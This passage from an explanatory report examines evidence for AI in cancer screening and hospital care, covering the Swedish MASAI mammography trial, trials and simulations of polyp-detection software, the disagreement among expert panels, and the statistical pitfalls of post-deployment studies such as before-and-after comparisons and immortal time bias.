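On balance, the platform evidence supports running experiments for longer but gives little support for treating retention as a surrogate for wellbeing, learning or health. Any platform that already has a long-running holdback group could test the link fairly cheaply by asking people in that group and the treatment group about their lives, as well as counting their visits. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations on a wellbeing questionnaire, it would need about 16 ÷ 0.05² = 6,400 replies from each group, a small number for a service with tens of millions of users. The survey would have to include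 people who had stopped using the service, even though they are the hardest to reach, because leaving them out would bias the comparison if different kinds of people had quit each version.

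## Cancer screening, where detection comes years before deaths

Screening programmes test people without symptoms to prevent deaths from cancer. Those deaths would come years later, so the first results of any new screening method are counts of tumours found. Randomised trials have shown that AI raises these counts in mammography (X-rays of the breast) and colonoscopy (examination of the large bowel with a camera), but they haven't measured whether fewer people die of cancer.

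### Why finding more cancers may not help

Suppose that without screening, a woman would be diagnosed with breast cancer at 63, after finding a lump, and die of it at 67. A mammogram instead finds the cancer at 60, but earlier treatment makes no difference and she still dies at 67. Screening has brought her diagnosis forward by three years, which is called the *lead time*. She now lives for seven years after diagnosis instead of four, so she counts as a five-year survivor, even though she lives no longer and spends three more years as a cancer patient.

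*Overdiagnosis* is the detection of a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death, because it grows too slowly or because the person dies of something else first. Treating such a cancer can only do harm, yet diagnosing more of them raises the survival rate. If doctors diagnose cancer in 100 women and 20 die of it, survival is 80%. If a more sensitive test adds 25 harmless cancers, survival rises to 84%, although the same 20 women die.

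Doctors can't tell which of their patients they have overdiagnosed, since almost all of them get treatment. The harm shows up only in total diagnoses. A comparison group without a new test will eventually have as many diagnoses if the test only finds cancers earlier, but will continue to have fewer if the test overdiagnoses.

A better early measure is the rate of interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screen, usually because of symptoms. Harmless cancers don't cause symptoms, so overdiagnosis can hardly inflate the count. According to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, about 30% of cancers in screened women are interval cancers, and they tend to be aggressive. Some grow quickly after the screen, some don't show up on a mammogram, and radiologists miss others. *Retrospective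 evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* describes their rate as a key quality indicator for screening programmes. But the rate is still a surrogate, because software that catches an aggressive tumour a few months earlier lowers it whether or not the woman lives any longer.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest completed trial of AI in cancer screening is Sweden's MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main result. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomised 105,934 women attending routine screening and excluded 19 from the analysis.

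In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images. The trial therefore tested AI as a replacement for much of the second reading. An interim analysis found that radiologists had 44% less reading to do, about what one would expect if a tenth of examinations scored 10.

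| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| **Women analysed** | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| **Cancers found at screening** | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| **Interval cancers** | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| **Sensitivity** | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| **Specificity** | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031). The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

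### Not worse, but not proven better

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, a design that makes sense when the new method has some other advantage, which here was saving radiologists' time. The researchers set the margin, the largest increase in interval cancers they would tolerate, at 20%, so the trial had to rule out a ratio of 1.20 or more. The upper end of the confidence interval was 1.18, which narrowly met the 20% margin but would not have met one of 15%.

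Choosing a margin is partly a value judgement. Twenty per cent of 1.76 per 1,000 is 0.35 per 1,000, so the researchers were prepared to risk up to 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women in exchange for much less reading. Someone who thinks that is too many can accept all the trial's data and still reject its conclusion.

Showing that AI *reduces* interval cancers would require the whole confidence interval to lie below 1, but it runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. In absolute terms, The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. The p value is 0.41, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

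Much of the coverage nevertheless treated the 12% as established. The Lancet's press text, which appeared in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), reports that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%. AusDoc put the figure in a headline. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, calls it a clinically relevant improvement. But the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* describes the difference as non-significant. The 12% is the best single estimate, though it rests on a difference of 11 cancers among more than 100,000 women. For someone who starts with no view either way, the data make a reduction roughly four times as likely as an increase.

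The press text also emphasises that the AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), large (38 against 48) or of more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive only. Even the largest difference, in aggressive subtypes, has a ratio of 0.73 with an interval from about 0.49 to 1.08, which includes 1 (no difference). The three counts also overlap, because a tumour can be invasive, large and aggressive.

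How big a trial would it take to confirm the 12%? The rule of thumb used for the Kenyan trial gives the answer. The average of the two rates is 0.001655 and the difference is 0.00021, so

n ≈ 16 × 0.001655 × 0.998 ÷ 0.00021² ≈ 600,000 women per arm.

That is about 11 times the size of MASAI. Trials in this field need to be huge partly because the possible improvement is limited. ecancer quotes estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20–30% of interval cancers on the previous mammogram. Catching all of those would reduce interval cancers by 20–30% at most, unless software can detect signs that radiologists miss even in hindsight.

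England has just started a larger trial, with nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). If half of them have AI-supported screening and interval cancers are as common as in Sweden, the trial could reliably detect a reduction of about 16% in those cancers. England invites women only every three years, which leaves more time for interval cancers to appear, so the trial may be able to detect somewhat smaller reductions.

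### What the extra cancers were

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than screening without it, but the AI group had only 11 fewer cancers diagnosed afterwards. The AI group therefore had 65 more diagnoses in total, or about 1.2 extra per 1,000 women (confidence interval roughly 0.2 to 2.2). Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screen, and others might never have caused any trouble, but we can't yet tell from the trial which are which.

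The higher sensitivity doesn't help settle this, because overdiagnosis raises sensitivity too. Suppose that all 76 extra cancers were harmless and AI prevented no interval cancers. Screening would then have found 338 of 431 cancers, a sensitivity of 78.4%. Two-thirds of the improvement in sensitivity would remain, even though no woman had benefited.

The European Cancer Prevention Organization's paper argues that the extra cancers suggest a real benefit, since most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is somewhat reassuring, because much of the worry about overdiagnosis concerns in-situ cancers, which have not invaded the surrounding tissue, and sensitivity rose only for invasive cancers. But one would expect to see small invasive tumours that had not spread whether screening was catching dangerous cancers early or finding slow ones that would have stayed harmless.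 Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, is more cautious, noting that none of the trial's three analyses had overdiagnosis or breast cancer deaths as an endpoint.

Later screening rounds could provide better evidence. If AI mostly found cancers early, the AI group should have about 65 fewer diagnoses than the comparison group over the next few rounds. If AI overdiagnosed, the gap in total diagnoses will remain. The test works only if both groups have the same kind of screening from then on, without AI. If everyone gets AI at the next round, the software will find harmless cancers in the comparison group as well, and the gap will close whatever its cause.

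Cancer registries can follow all these women for decades at little cost. They record new tumours, how advanced they are and, when linked to death records, who dies of them. A fall in advanced cancers would be stronger evidence than a rise in small ones. But following women through registries doesn't make the trial any larger. If 2 in 1,000 women would die of breast cancer within ten years, and AI prevented one in 20 of those deaths, detecting the difference would take about 3.1 million women per arm. A trial of AI reading that measures deaths is therefore unlikely ever to happen, and the case for a benefit will have to be based on interval and advanced cancers.

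### A larger effect in women at higher risk

Small trials can detect effects on interval cancers if they enrol women who are likely to develop these cancers. ScreenTrustMRI, another Swedish trial, used software to pick out women whose mammograms were clear but whose images suggested a high risk of cancer, and randomised 1,315 of them to have an MRI scan or not. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports the results after 27 months. The main outcome was "early detection failure", meaning an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 mm or a cancer that had reached the lymph nodes. The rate was 4.8 per 1,000 with MRI and 26.1 without. The rate of interval cancers alone was 19.4 per 1,000 lower with MRI, about 90 times the difference in MASAI.

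If the two groups were about the same size, those rates amount to about 3 women in one group and 17 in the other, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The effect also comes mainly from MRI. Every woman in the trial had a high AI score, so the trial can't show that the software selected women better than another method would have. The researchers point out that interval cancers fell by only 4.1 per 1,000 in DENSE, a Dutch trial that offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts. That suggests the software selected well, but the two trials enrolled different populations. Randomising women to selection by AI or by density would be a fairer test.

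### More polyps, but no data on cancers

Unlike mammography, colonoscopy can prevent cancers as well as find them, because most bowel cancers develop from *adenomas*, benign growths that a doctor can remove during the examination. Computer-aided detection software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The usual measure of success is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

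Researchers have tested this software in 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) gives the pooled results in its position statement, *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*. The adenoma detection rate was 44.7% with the software and 36.7% without it. For advanced growths, which are the most likely to turn into cancer, the rates were 12.7% and 11.5%. Doctors also found polyps with no potential to become cancer in 34.0% of patients with the software and 28.8% without it.

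For every 100 people examined, the software led doctors to find an adenoma in about eight more people, an advanced growth in one more and a polyp that didn't matter in five more. None of the trials measured how many people later developed bowel cancer or died of it. The more recent *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy* (Downes, Dadswell and colleagues, 2026) reviews 52 studies and compares individual products on detection, accuracy, duration and adverse events, but not on later cancers or deaths.

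Overdiagnosis matters here too, though of polyps rather than cancers. Most small adenomas never become malignant, but guidelines recommend further colonoscopies, known as surveillance, for many people who have had adenomas. Finding more adenomas therefore puts more people under surveillance.

### Filling the gap with a simulation

*Benefits, burden, and harms of computer aided polyp detection with artificial intelligence* (Hassan, Repici and colleagues, 2025) estimated the missing outcomes with a microsimulation. This is a program that creates imaginary people and moves each of them between states of health over time, using probabilities taken from real data. The simulation followed groups of 100,000 imaginary Europeans aged 60 to 69 for ten years, with and without AI.

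According to the ESGE statement, the model took the effect of colonoscopy screening on cancer from a multinational randomised trial and survival from Nordic records. The software raised the adenoma detection rate, and the model converted that increase into fewer cancers using an observational study of how doctors' detection rates relate to their patients' later risk of cancer. The model also assumed that everyone invited for screening or surveillance attends.

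| Per 10,000 people screened by colonoscopy, over ten years | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bowel cancers** | 82 | 71 | 11 fewer |
| **Deaths from bowel cancer** | 15 | 13 | 2 fewer |
| **People who need surveillance colonoscopies** | 2,645 | 3,282 | 637 more |

The range for cancers runs from 43 fewer to 21 more, so the model is compatible with no benefit. Only the increase in surveillance is clear. Hassan and colleagues grade every outcome as low certainty, and their results were sensitive to assumptions about how screening affects cancer and how the software affects detection.

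The weakest step is from adenomas to cancers. The model is in effect a surrogate index whose weights come from comparing doctors. Patients of doctors who find many adenomas get fewer cancers afterwards, but those doctors may also be more careful in general, and better at spotting large or flat growths and removing them completely. Software that mostly helps doctors find more small adenomas could raise an average doctor's detection rate to that of a very good doctor without giving patients the same protection, and the model would then overestimate the benefit.

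On the other hand, ten years may be too short. A small adenoma often takes longer than that to become a cancer, so some of the benefit of removing it would come after the simulation ends. An earlier American model, *Cost-effectiveness of artificial intelligence for screening colonoscopy*, followed simulated people from age 50 to 100, with a colonoscopy every ten years until 80. It estimated that AI would prevent around 7,200 cancers and 2,000 deaths in the US population (Medical Xpress, 2022). Mori, who worked on both models, warned at the time that nobody yet knew whether the estimates were correct.

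The American figures don't necessarily conflict with a reduction of 11 cancers per 10,000 people, though they sound far more impressive. If 6.5 million people had the examination, that reduction would also come to about 7,200 fewer cancers.

### Three panels, three recommendations

Three expert panels used this evidence to decide whether doctors should use the software. The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) and the BMJ's guideline programme shared the work of reviewing it, according to The Hospitalist (2025), but reached different conclusions.

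In *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (2025), the BMJ panel makes a weak recommendation against routine use of the software for adults who have agreed to a colonoscopy, but adds that individual decisions may be appropriate where it is available. The American panel makes no recommendation for or against it (Sultan, *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy*). The ESGE panel makes a weak recommendation for the software, reasoning that most well-informed patients would want it.

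They hardly disagree about the facts. Sultan cites the same figures as the ESGE statement, 11 cancers and two deaths avoided per 10,000 people, with 635 more people under surveillance. The certainty ratings differ slightly, since the Americans rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for all the critical outcomes and ESGE rates it as low for deaths. But the agreement on the numbers doesn't independently confirm them, because all three panels relied on the same model, and Sultan was one of its authors.

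Some of the difference arises because the panels asked different questions. The BMJ guideline covers people who have a colonoscopy because of symptoms, whom ESGE left out. The Americans also weighed costs, while the BMJ panel considered only the individual patient and left resources for a later update.

Most of the disagreement is about values, as the ESGE ballot shows. Members chose between two prepared statements. Both described the benefits as uncertain and listed the same burdens of more surveillance, anxiety and overdiagnosis. One placed more value on possibly avoiding cancer and death, and the other on avoiding the burdens. The vote was 13 to 6, so nearly a third of the voters sided with the BMJ panel, and ESGE would have recommended against the software if four more had done so.

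For one person, the model's estimates amount to about a 1 in 900 chance of avoiding bowel cancer over ten years and a 1 in 5,000 chance of avoiding death from it. In return, the person takes on a 1 in 16 chance of needing surveillance they would otherwise have avoided. People could reasonably choose either way.

Part of the dispute, however, is a factual question about what patients want. According to ESGE's statement for the software, most well-informed patients would favour it, but according to the rejected statement, most would not. The BMJ panel's review found that patients value lower mortality but worry about anxiety, overdiagnosis and repeated examinations. ESGE found no relevant studies of preferences about the software, so both panels had to guess. The BMJ panel included three patients, whereas ESGE chose its panel from members with expertise in colonoscopy. Showing the model's estimates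 to a few hundred people awaiting a colonoscopy and asking them to choose would be much cheaper than another detection trial.

The answer might also depend on why someone is having a colonoscopy. Many European countries offer one only after a stool test has found blood. Puig and Pellisé (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, note that advanced growths are more common in this group, and that an imperfect examination is more likely to lead to a later cancer. In the simulation, about 52% of these people needed surveillance even without AI, and AI added less than a percentage point. For each cancer avoided, 16 extra people were put under surveillance, compared with 58 when colonoscopy is the first test. The trade-off looks better, but the estimated effect on cancer was again compatible with zero.

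The burden also depends on surveillance rules. If doctors stopped recalling people who had only one or two tiny adenomas, the software would create less extra work, and the BMJ panel's main objection would be much weaker. The AGA plans to update its guideline within one to two years as evidence on patient outcomes comes in.

### Testing polyp detection in routine practice

Doctors in trials know that researchers are counting the adenomas they find, and early studies in ordinary practice generally did not find the benefit the trials had shown. Three randomised studies reported in 2026 were closer to routine conditions and had mixed results.

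*多花不到1分鐘！台大證實「AI輔助大腸鏡」提升腺瘤偵測率* (趙, 2026) reports a trial in which four hospitals in Taiwan randomised 1,356 people to colonoscopy with or without AI software. Doctors found adenomas in 59% of people examined with the software and 53% of those examined without it, and the gain was mainly in growths smaller than 1 cm. The detection rate rose most among less experienced doctors, from about 48% to 58%.

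A German trial in private practices found almost no difference in detection rates with AI (34.5%) and without it (32.9%), according to ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Colorectal Lesion Detection Falls Short In Private Practice Trial* (2026). All ten doctors had performed more than 10,000 colonoscopies, so perhaps they had little left to gain. But with 914 patients, the confidence interval runs from about 4.5 percentage points worse to 7.7 points better, so the trial doesn't rule out a worthwhile improvement.

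*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) describes by far the largest test, in which the US Veterans Health Administration installed the software at 42 randomly selected facilities and compared them with 97 others. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, a net gain of 4.9 points. The gain was similar for doctors with low and high detection rates, which suggests that experts can benefit too. Dominitz told GI & Hepatology News that this surprised him (*AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*).

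The 4.9 points are the effect of having the software available, since the researchers had no record of whether doctors switched it on for a given patient. They also had no data on polyp size. The number of cancers found during the examinations did not differ significantly. Neither did the removal of harmless tissue, so the burden may be lighter than the earlier trials suggested. Dominitz and colleagues say the effects on later cancers and on doctors' unaided skill are still unknown.

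The Veterans Health Administration has since decided to buy the devices for all its facilities, so future patients will have no comparison group. But it could follow the people it has already examined, because many of them won't need another colonoscopy for years. The simulation predicts that 34 in 10,000 people will develop bowel cancer in the ten years after a colonoscopy without AI, and 23 after one with it. If those figures are right, comparing the 35,399 examinations at facilities that had the software with the 75,415 at facilities that didn't would have about a 90% chance of detecting the difference. This calculation treats each examination as a separate person and ignores clustering by facility. If the benefit shrinks in line with the smaller gain in detection, to about seven fewer cancers per 10,000, the chance falls to about 50%.

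## Studying outcomes after a system is already in use

Few AI systems are tested in a randomised trial before they enter routine use. Researchers can still run a *post-deployment study*, which examines outcomes in ordinary practice, usually without random assignment. Hospital records and cancer registries make these studies cheap to run, and some include millions of people. But even a large study needs a counterfactual, which is an estimate of what would have happened without the system, and the main designs differ in what they use for it.

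| Design | What stands in for the counterfactual | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Before-and-after** | Earlier patients at the same hospital | Anything else that changed over time |
| **Interrupted time series** | The earlier trend, projected forward | Anything else that began at the same moment |
| **Difference-in-differences** | The hospital's earlier results, plus the change at hospitals without the system | The hospitals would have changed by different amounts anyway |
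| **Threshold comparison** | Patients who scored just too low to trigger an alert | Something else also changes at that score |
| **Target trial emulation** | Similar patients who went without the system from the same starting point | The patients differ in ways nobody recorded |

The before-and-after study is the simplest and weakest design. Suppose 22% of a hospital's high-risk patients die in one quarter, and the rate then falls by half a point every quarter for unrelated reasons. If the hospital installs useless software after a year, its average death rate will be 21.25% in the year before and 19.25% in the year after, an apparent improvement of two points. An *interrupted time series* avoids this mistake by comparing the actual death rate with a projection of the earlier trend.

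Boussina's team used this approach when two US emergency departments introduced a sepsis alert. The death rate was 1.9 percentage points below the projection (confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5). The study did not include any hospitals without the alert for comparison, so, as Taj and colleagues note, anything else the departments introduced at the time could explain the difference.

### Subtracting the change somewhere else

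A *difference-in-differences* study measures how much outcomes changed where people got the system (A), then subtracts the change over the same period where people did not (B):

effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

The Veterans Health Administration's test of polyp-detection software can serve as an example. In the data from Dominitz and colleagues, A is the 42 facilities with the software, B is the 97 without it, and the outcome is the adenoma detection rate:

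effect = (54.9 − 50.7) − (51.1 − 51.8) = 4.2 + 0.7 = 4.9 percentage points

A before-and-after study of the first group would have put the effect at 4.2 points and missed the slight decline elsewhere. Comparing the two groups only after the launch would have given 3.8 points, because the facilities with the software started from a lower rate.

The method assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without the system, outcomes in A would have changed by the same amount as they did in B. The two groups don't have to start at the same level. The assumption is believable for the veterans' facilities because chance decided which ones got the software. It is less believable when hospitals choose for themselves, because hospitals keen on AI may also be improving in other ways. Researchers usually check whether the groups moved together before the launch, which helps but can't show that they would have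 continued to do so.

The answer can also depend on whether change is measured in percentage points or as a proportion of the starting rate. Suppose the death rate falls from 20% to 18.5% in a hospital with an alert, and from 10% to 9% in one without. The first hospital improved by half a percentage point more than the second, which suggests the alert helped. But the second hospital's rate fell by a tenth, and the same proportional fall would have taken the first hospital to 18%, so by that measure the alert did harm. Neither measure is always right, and the problem is smaller when the groups start from similar levels.

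Many health systems introduce software in stages without randomising the order, as with Advance Alert Monitor. Permanent differences between early and late hospitals, such as better staffing, cancel out in a difference-in-differences analysis, but a difference in how fast they were improving does not. Analysts should also compare each new adopter only with hospitals that have not yet switched. The usual regression, with fixed terms for each hospital and period, also uses earlier adopters as a comparison, and it can make a growing benefit look like harm just as it can in a stepped-wedge trial. (Economists who study AI and jobs use the same design and face the same problem.)

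### A deterioration score in 11 New Jersey hospitals

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital system in New Jersey, evaluated the Epic Deterioration Index, a score included in Epic's electronic records software. According to *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026), the software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes from 31 variables, including vital signs and laboratory results. When a score passes 60, the software sends a message to the phones of the hospital's rapid response team, critical care staff who go to patients in trouble. It sends no message if the patient is already in intensive care or has triggered a similar alert in the past six hours.

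Nahass, Hanna and their co-authors published the results in *NEJM AI* in July 2026. Among 23,132 high-risk patients, the share who died in hospital fell from 23.1% before the system was introduced to 18.6% afterwards, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. After adjustment for patients' risk, the odds of death were 18% lower.

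This is a before-and-after comparison with statistical adjustment. The raw figures give a 24% fall in the odds, so differences in measured risk account for about a quarter of the improvement. Applied to the original rate of 23.1%, the adjusted result implies a death rate of about 19.8%, or 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 patients rather than 4.5. (Pennic describes the result as an 18% reduction in mortality, but when deaths are this common, an 18% fall in the odds is only a 14% fall in the risk.)

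Along with introducing the algorithm, the hospitals trained their staff and reorganised their response teams. Andy Anderson, the health system's chief medical officer and a co-author, told Southwick (2026, *Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker*) that the project showed a need to standardise the teams and have a full one available around the clock. A hospital that previously had no full team at night could save lives by adding one, even without the algorithm. The health system was also still moving its hospitals onto Epic's records, a project due to finish in October 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

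The researchers attribute the lower mortality to the combination of training, awareness, alerts and response teams. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, credits the way people worked together around the software, not the software.

The extra visits by response teams probably can't explain the whole drop in deaths. The teams evaluated patients in 25.3% of high-risk stays before and 37.5% after, or about 12 more per 100. To prevent 3.3 deaths per 100 stays on their own, those visits would have had to save about 27 of every 100 additional patients seen, but only 23 in 100 high-risk patients were dying before. The visits could have had that effect if they went to patients who were much sicker than average, or if the teams also reached their usual patients sooner. Otherwise, part of the drop must have another cause.

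A hospital that plans to copy the whole programme can use the study's result even though it doesn't separate the effect of the score from that of the teams. But Perry (2026), in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*, cites a figure of 43.7% for Epic's share of the US market for acute care records, so many hospitals could switch on the score without building the teams. The RWJBarnabas study gives those hospitals little reason to expect the same result.

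The rollout offered a better comparison. The flagship hospital began a pilot in May 2023, three more hospitals followed later that year, and the tool went live across the system the following March. For about ten months, some hospitals had the alerts and others did not. A difference-in-differences analysis of those months would remove the effect of anything that changed in all the hospitals together, such as a milder flu season. It still couldn't separate the algorithm's effect from the teams' effect where the two were introduced together. To separate them, some hospitals would need the same teams and training with a simpler warning score.

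### Patients just above and just below the threshold

A score with a cut-off allows another comparison. If an alert fires at a fixed score, patients just below it and patients just above it should be almost equally ill, but only the second group gets the alert. A sudden jump in outcomes at the cut-off is therefore probably due to the alert. Statisticians call this a *regression discontinuity* design:

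effect at the threshold = average outcome just above − average outcome just below

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) compared patients just above and just below the alert threshold of the same Epic score, on four general medical wards of one academic hospital. The alert prompted nurses and doctors to review the patient together. The main outcome was escalation, meaning a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. The risk of escalation was 10.4 percentage points lower for patients just above the threshold (confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1).

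Comparing patients just above and below the threshold avoids the main weakness of the New Jersey study. Both groups were on the same wards in the same months, with the same staff and training, so none of these can explain the gap. Patients' measured characteristics also did not jump at the threshold. However, the estimate is imprecise. Only 963 of the 9,938 patients admitted were close enough to the threshold for the main analysis, and the interval runs from almost no effect to a very large one. The result also applies only to patients near the threshold, while the sickest patients, who may have the most to gain, score far above it.

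This study counts a call to the response team as a bad result, whereas in New Jersey the system was supposed to work by increasing the team's visits. Both can be reasonable, since a ward that treats patients early may not need to call for help. So a rise or fall in escalations isn't good evidence about patients' health without data on deaths or disability.

Scores that change every 15 minutes can also bias the comparison if researchers sort patients by the highest score they ever reached. Patients who responded well to treatment after an alert would peak just above the threshold, while those who got worse would score too high to be included, making the alert look better than it was. The analysis has to use a score from before the alert could have had any effect.

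### Alerts that staff acted on and alerts they did not

In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied DeepCARS, the software in the VITAL-MD trial, at one South Korean hospital during 2023. Of 35,627 admissions to general wards, 2,906 triggered an alert. The researchers put patients in an "AI-guided" group if staff reassessed or treated them within 24 hours, and in a "usual care" group otherwise.

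| | AI-guided | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| **Admissions** | 1,409 | 1,497 |
| **Cardiac arrests on the ward** | 15 (1.06%) | 31 (2.07%) |
| **Deaths in hospital** | 24 (1.70%) | 41 (2.74%) |

The adjusted risk ratio for cardiac arrest was 0.54 (0.20 to 0.88). However, the software produced alerts for both groups, so the study compared responding to an alert with not responding. It can't show whether having the software at the hospital made patients better off.

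The comparison isn't a fair test of responding either, because the groups depend on what happened after the alert. If a patient's heart stopped two hours after the alert, while a doctor was on the way, the patient would presumably count as usual care because nobody had responded yet. Patients could enter the AI-guided group only if they had no arrest before the response. Epidemiologists call this *immortal time bias*, because one group includes a period when, by definition, its members could not have had the outcome.

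With so few arrests, a small bias could explain the difference between the groups. The difference would disappear if eight of the 31 arrests in the usual care group happened before staff could respond, and those patients belonged in the other group. Early arrests are to be expected, since the software is meant to predict arrests within 24 hours. The study's survival curves worsen the problem by measuring time from the response in one group and from the alert in the other.

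Staffing could explain some of the difference too. The rapid response team worked from 7:00 to 18:00 on weekdays, 55 of the week's 168 hours. Park and colleagues acknowledge that many usual-care patients arrived outside those hours, when fewer staff were available. A patient who deteriorates at 3 a.m. is less likely to get a response and may also get worse care in other ways. The analysis adjusted for the weekday of admission but not for the hour of the alert, and the hospital couldn't supply data on patients' other illnesses.

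Usual-care patients were older and had worse scores on admission, but the AI-guided patients had slightly worse conventional warning scores when the alert fired. Park and colleagues argue that their result is robust because its E-value is 3.11, which means that an unmeasured factor would have to be associated with both the response and cardiac arrest by a risk ratio of about 3.1 each to explain away the whole estimate. But a factor with ratios of 1.54 would be enough to bring the confidence interval up to 1, and night-time staffing could plausibly have associations that strong. E-values also address only confounding, not bias from immortal time.

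Outcomes were also ten times as frequent when staff took 20 to 24 hours to respond as when they took less than four. This is weaker evidence for acting quickly than it seems, because the whole AI-guided group had only 15 arrests and 24 deaths, spread across all the response times.

A *target trial emulation* would deal with the timing. Researchers describe the randomised trial they would ideally run, including who is eligible, when follow-up starts and which courses of action it compares, and then imitate each part with existing records. Here, follow-up would start at the alert for every patient, and the trial would compare responding within 24 hours with not responding in that time. If a patient's heart stops after two hours without a response, their care up to then is consistent with both rules, so the arrest is counted under both. This removes the head start, but not the effects of unrecorded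 reasons why staff didn't respond to some patients.

It is simpler to group patients by something other than how staff respond to an alert. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a non-randomised study of 2,740 patients in which staff received real-time alerts for one group, while the software created alerts for the other group but never sent them. Patients in both groups triggered alerts, and their grouping did not depend on how staff reacted.

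### Two eras of colonoscopy

The boldest claim for AI in colonoscopy comes from a before-and-after study of more than three million examinations. Butt's team used a US network of health records to compare people aged 45 and over who had a colonoscopy in 2015–2019, before AI was common, with those who had one in 2022–2025. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) reports that 0.21% of the earlier group were diagnosed with bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months after the examination, compared with 0.11% of the later group, a 47% reduction.

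The groups matched on age, other illnesses and the reason for the examination, among other things. But the researchers grouped people by examination date, not by whether the doctor used AI. If doctors used AI in half of the later examinations, it would have had to prevent 94% of these cancers in that half to account for the whole reduction. If they used it in fewer than 47%, it could not have accounted for the whole reduction even by preventing every such cancer in the examinations where it was used.

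Butt lists other changes between the two periods: quality improvement programmes, more attention to doctors' detection rates, and new surveillance guidelines. He describes the result as a temporal association and would not attribute all of it to AI. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC* (2026) interprets the findings less carefully, as suggesting that better detection leads to meaningful clinical benefit.

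The length of follow-up may matter more than any of these. Everyone in the earlier group had their colonoscopy long enough ago to complete 36 months of follow-up. When Butt's team presented the results in May 2026, someone examined in late 2025 had barely reached six months, the point at which cancers begin to count. If the later examinations were spread evenly over the four years and the records ended in December 2025, the later group would have had, on average, only 17 of the 30 months in which a cancer could count. If cancers also appeared at a steady rate, the recorded figure would fall from 0.21% to about 0.12%, nearly the whole reduction, even if no one's risk had changed.

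An analysis that allowed for unequal follow-up would avoid this, but the results are plain percentages. The cancer comparison also included nearly 1.6 million people per group, slightly more than the comparison of early results. Requiring three full years of follow-up would have made the later group much smaller.

Other figures also suggest a problem with the study. Adenomas were recorded in 1.8% of people in the earlier period and 3.6% in the later one, whereas doctors at the veterans' facilities found them in about half. The network evidently lacks records of most adenomas, so the doubling could reflect better recording. The reduction in cancers is also too large for such a short period. The European simulation predicted 11 fewer cancers per 10,000 people over ten years, and this study found 10 fewer within three, although small adenomas usually take much longer than that to become cancers.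 The study included so many people that its p values are tiny, which rules out chance but no other explanation.

### How computer-aided mammography spread

An earlier generation of detection software became standard in American breast screening before anyone knew whether it helped. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved computer-aided detection for mammography in 1998. The software marked suspicious areas on the image, and the radiologist decided whether to investigate them. Early support came largely from laboratory studies in which the programs marked cancers on selected mammograms.

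In 2001, radiologists still used the software for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. The next year, Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payment for mammograms read with the software. By 2008, radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

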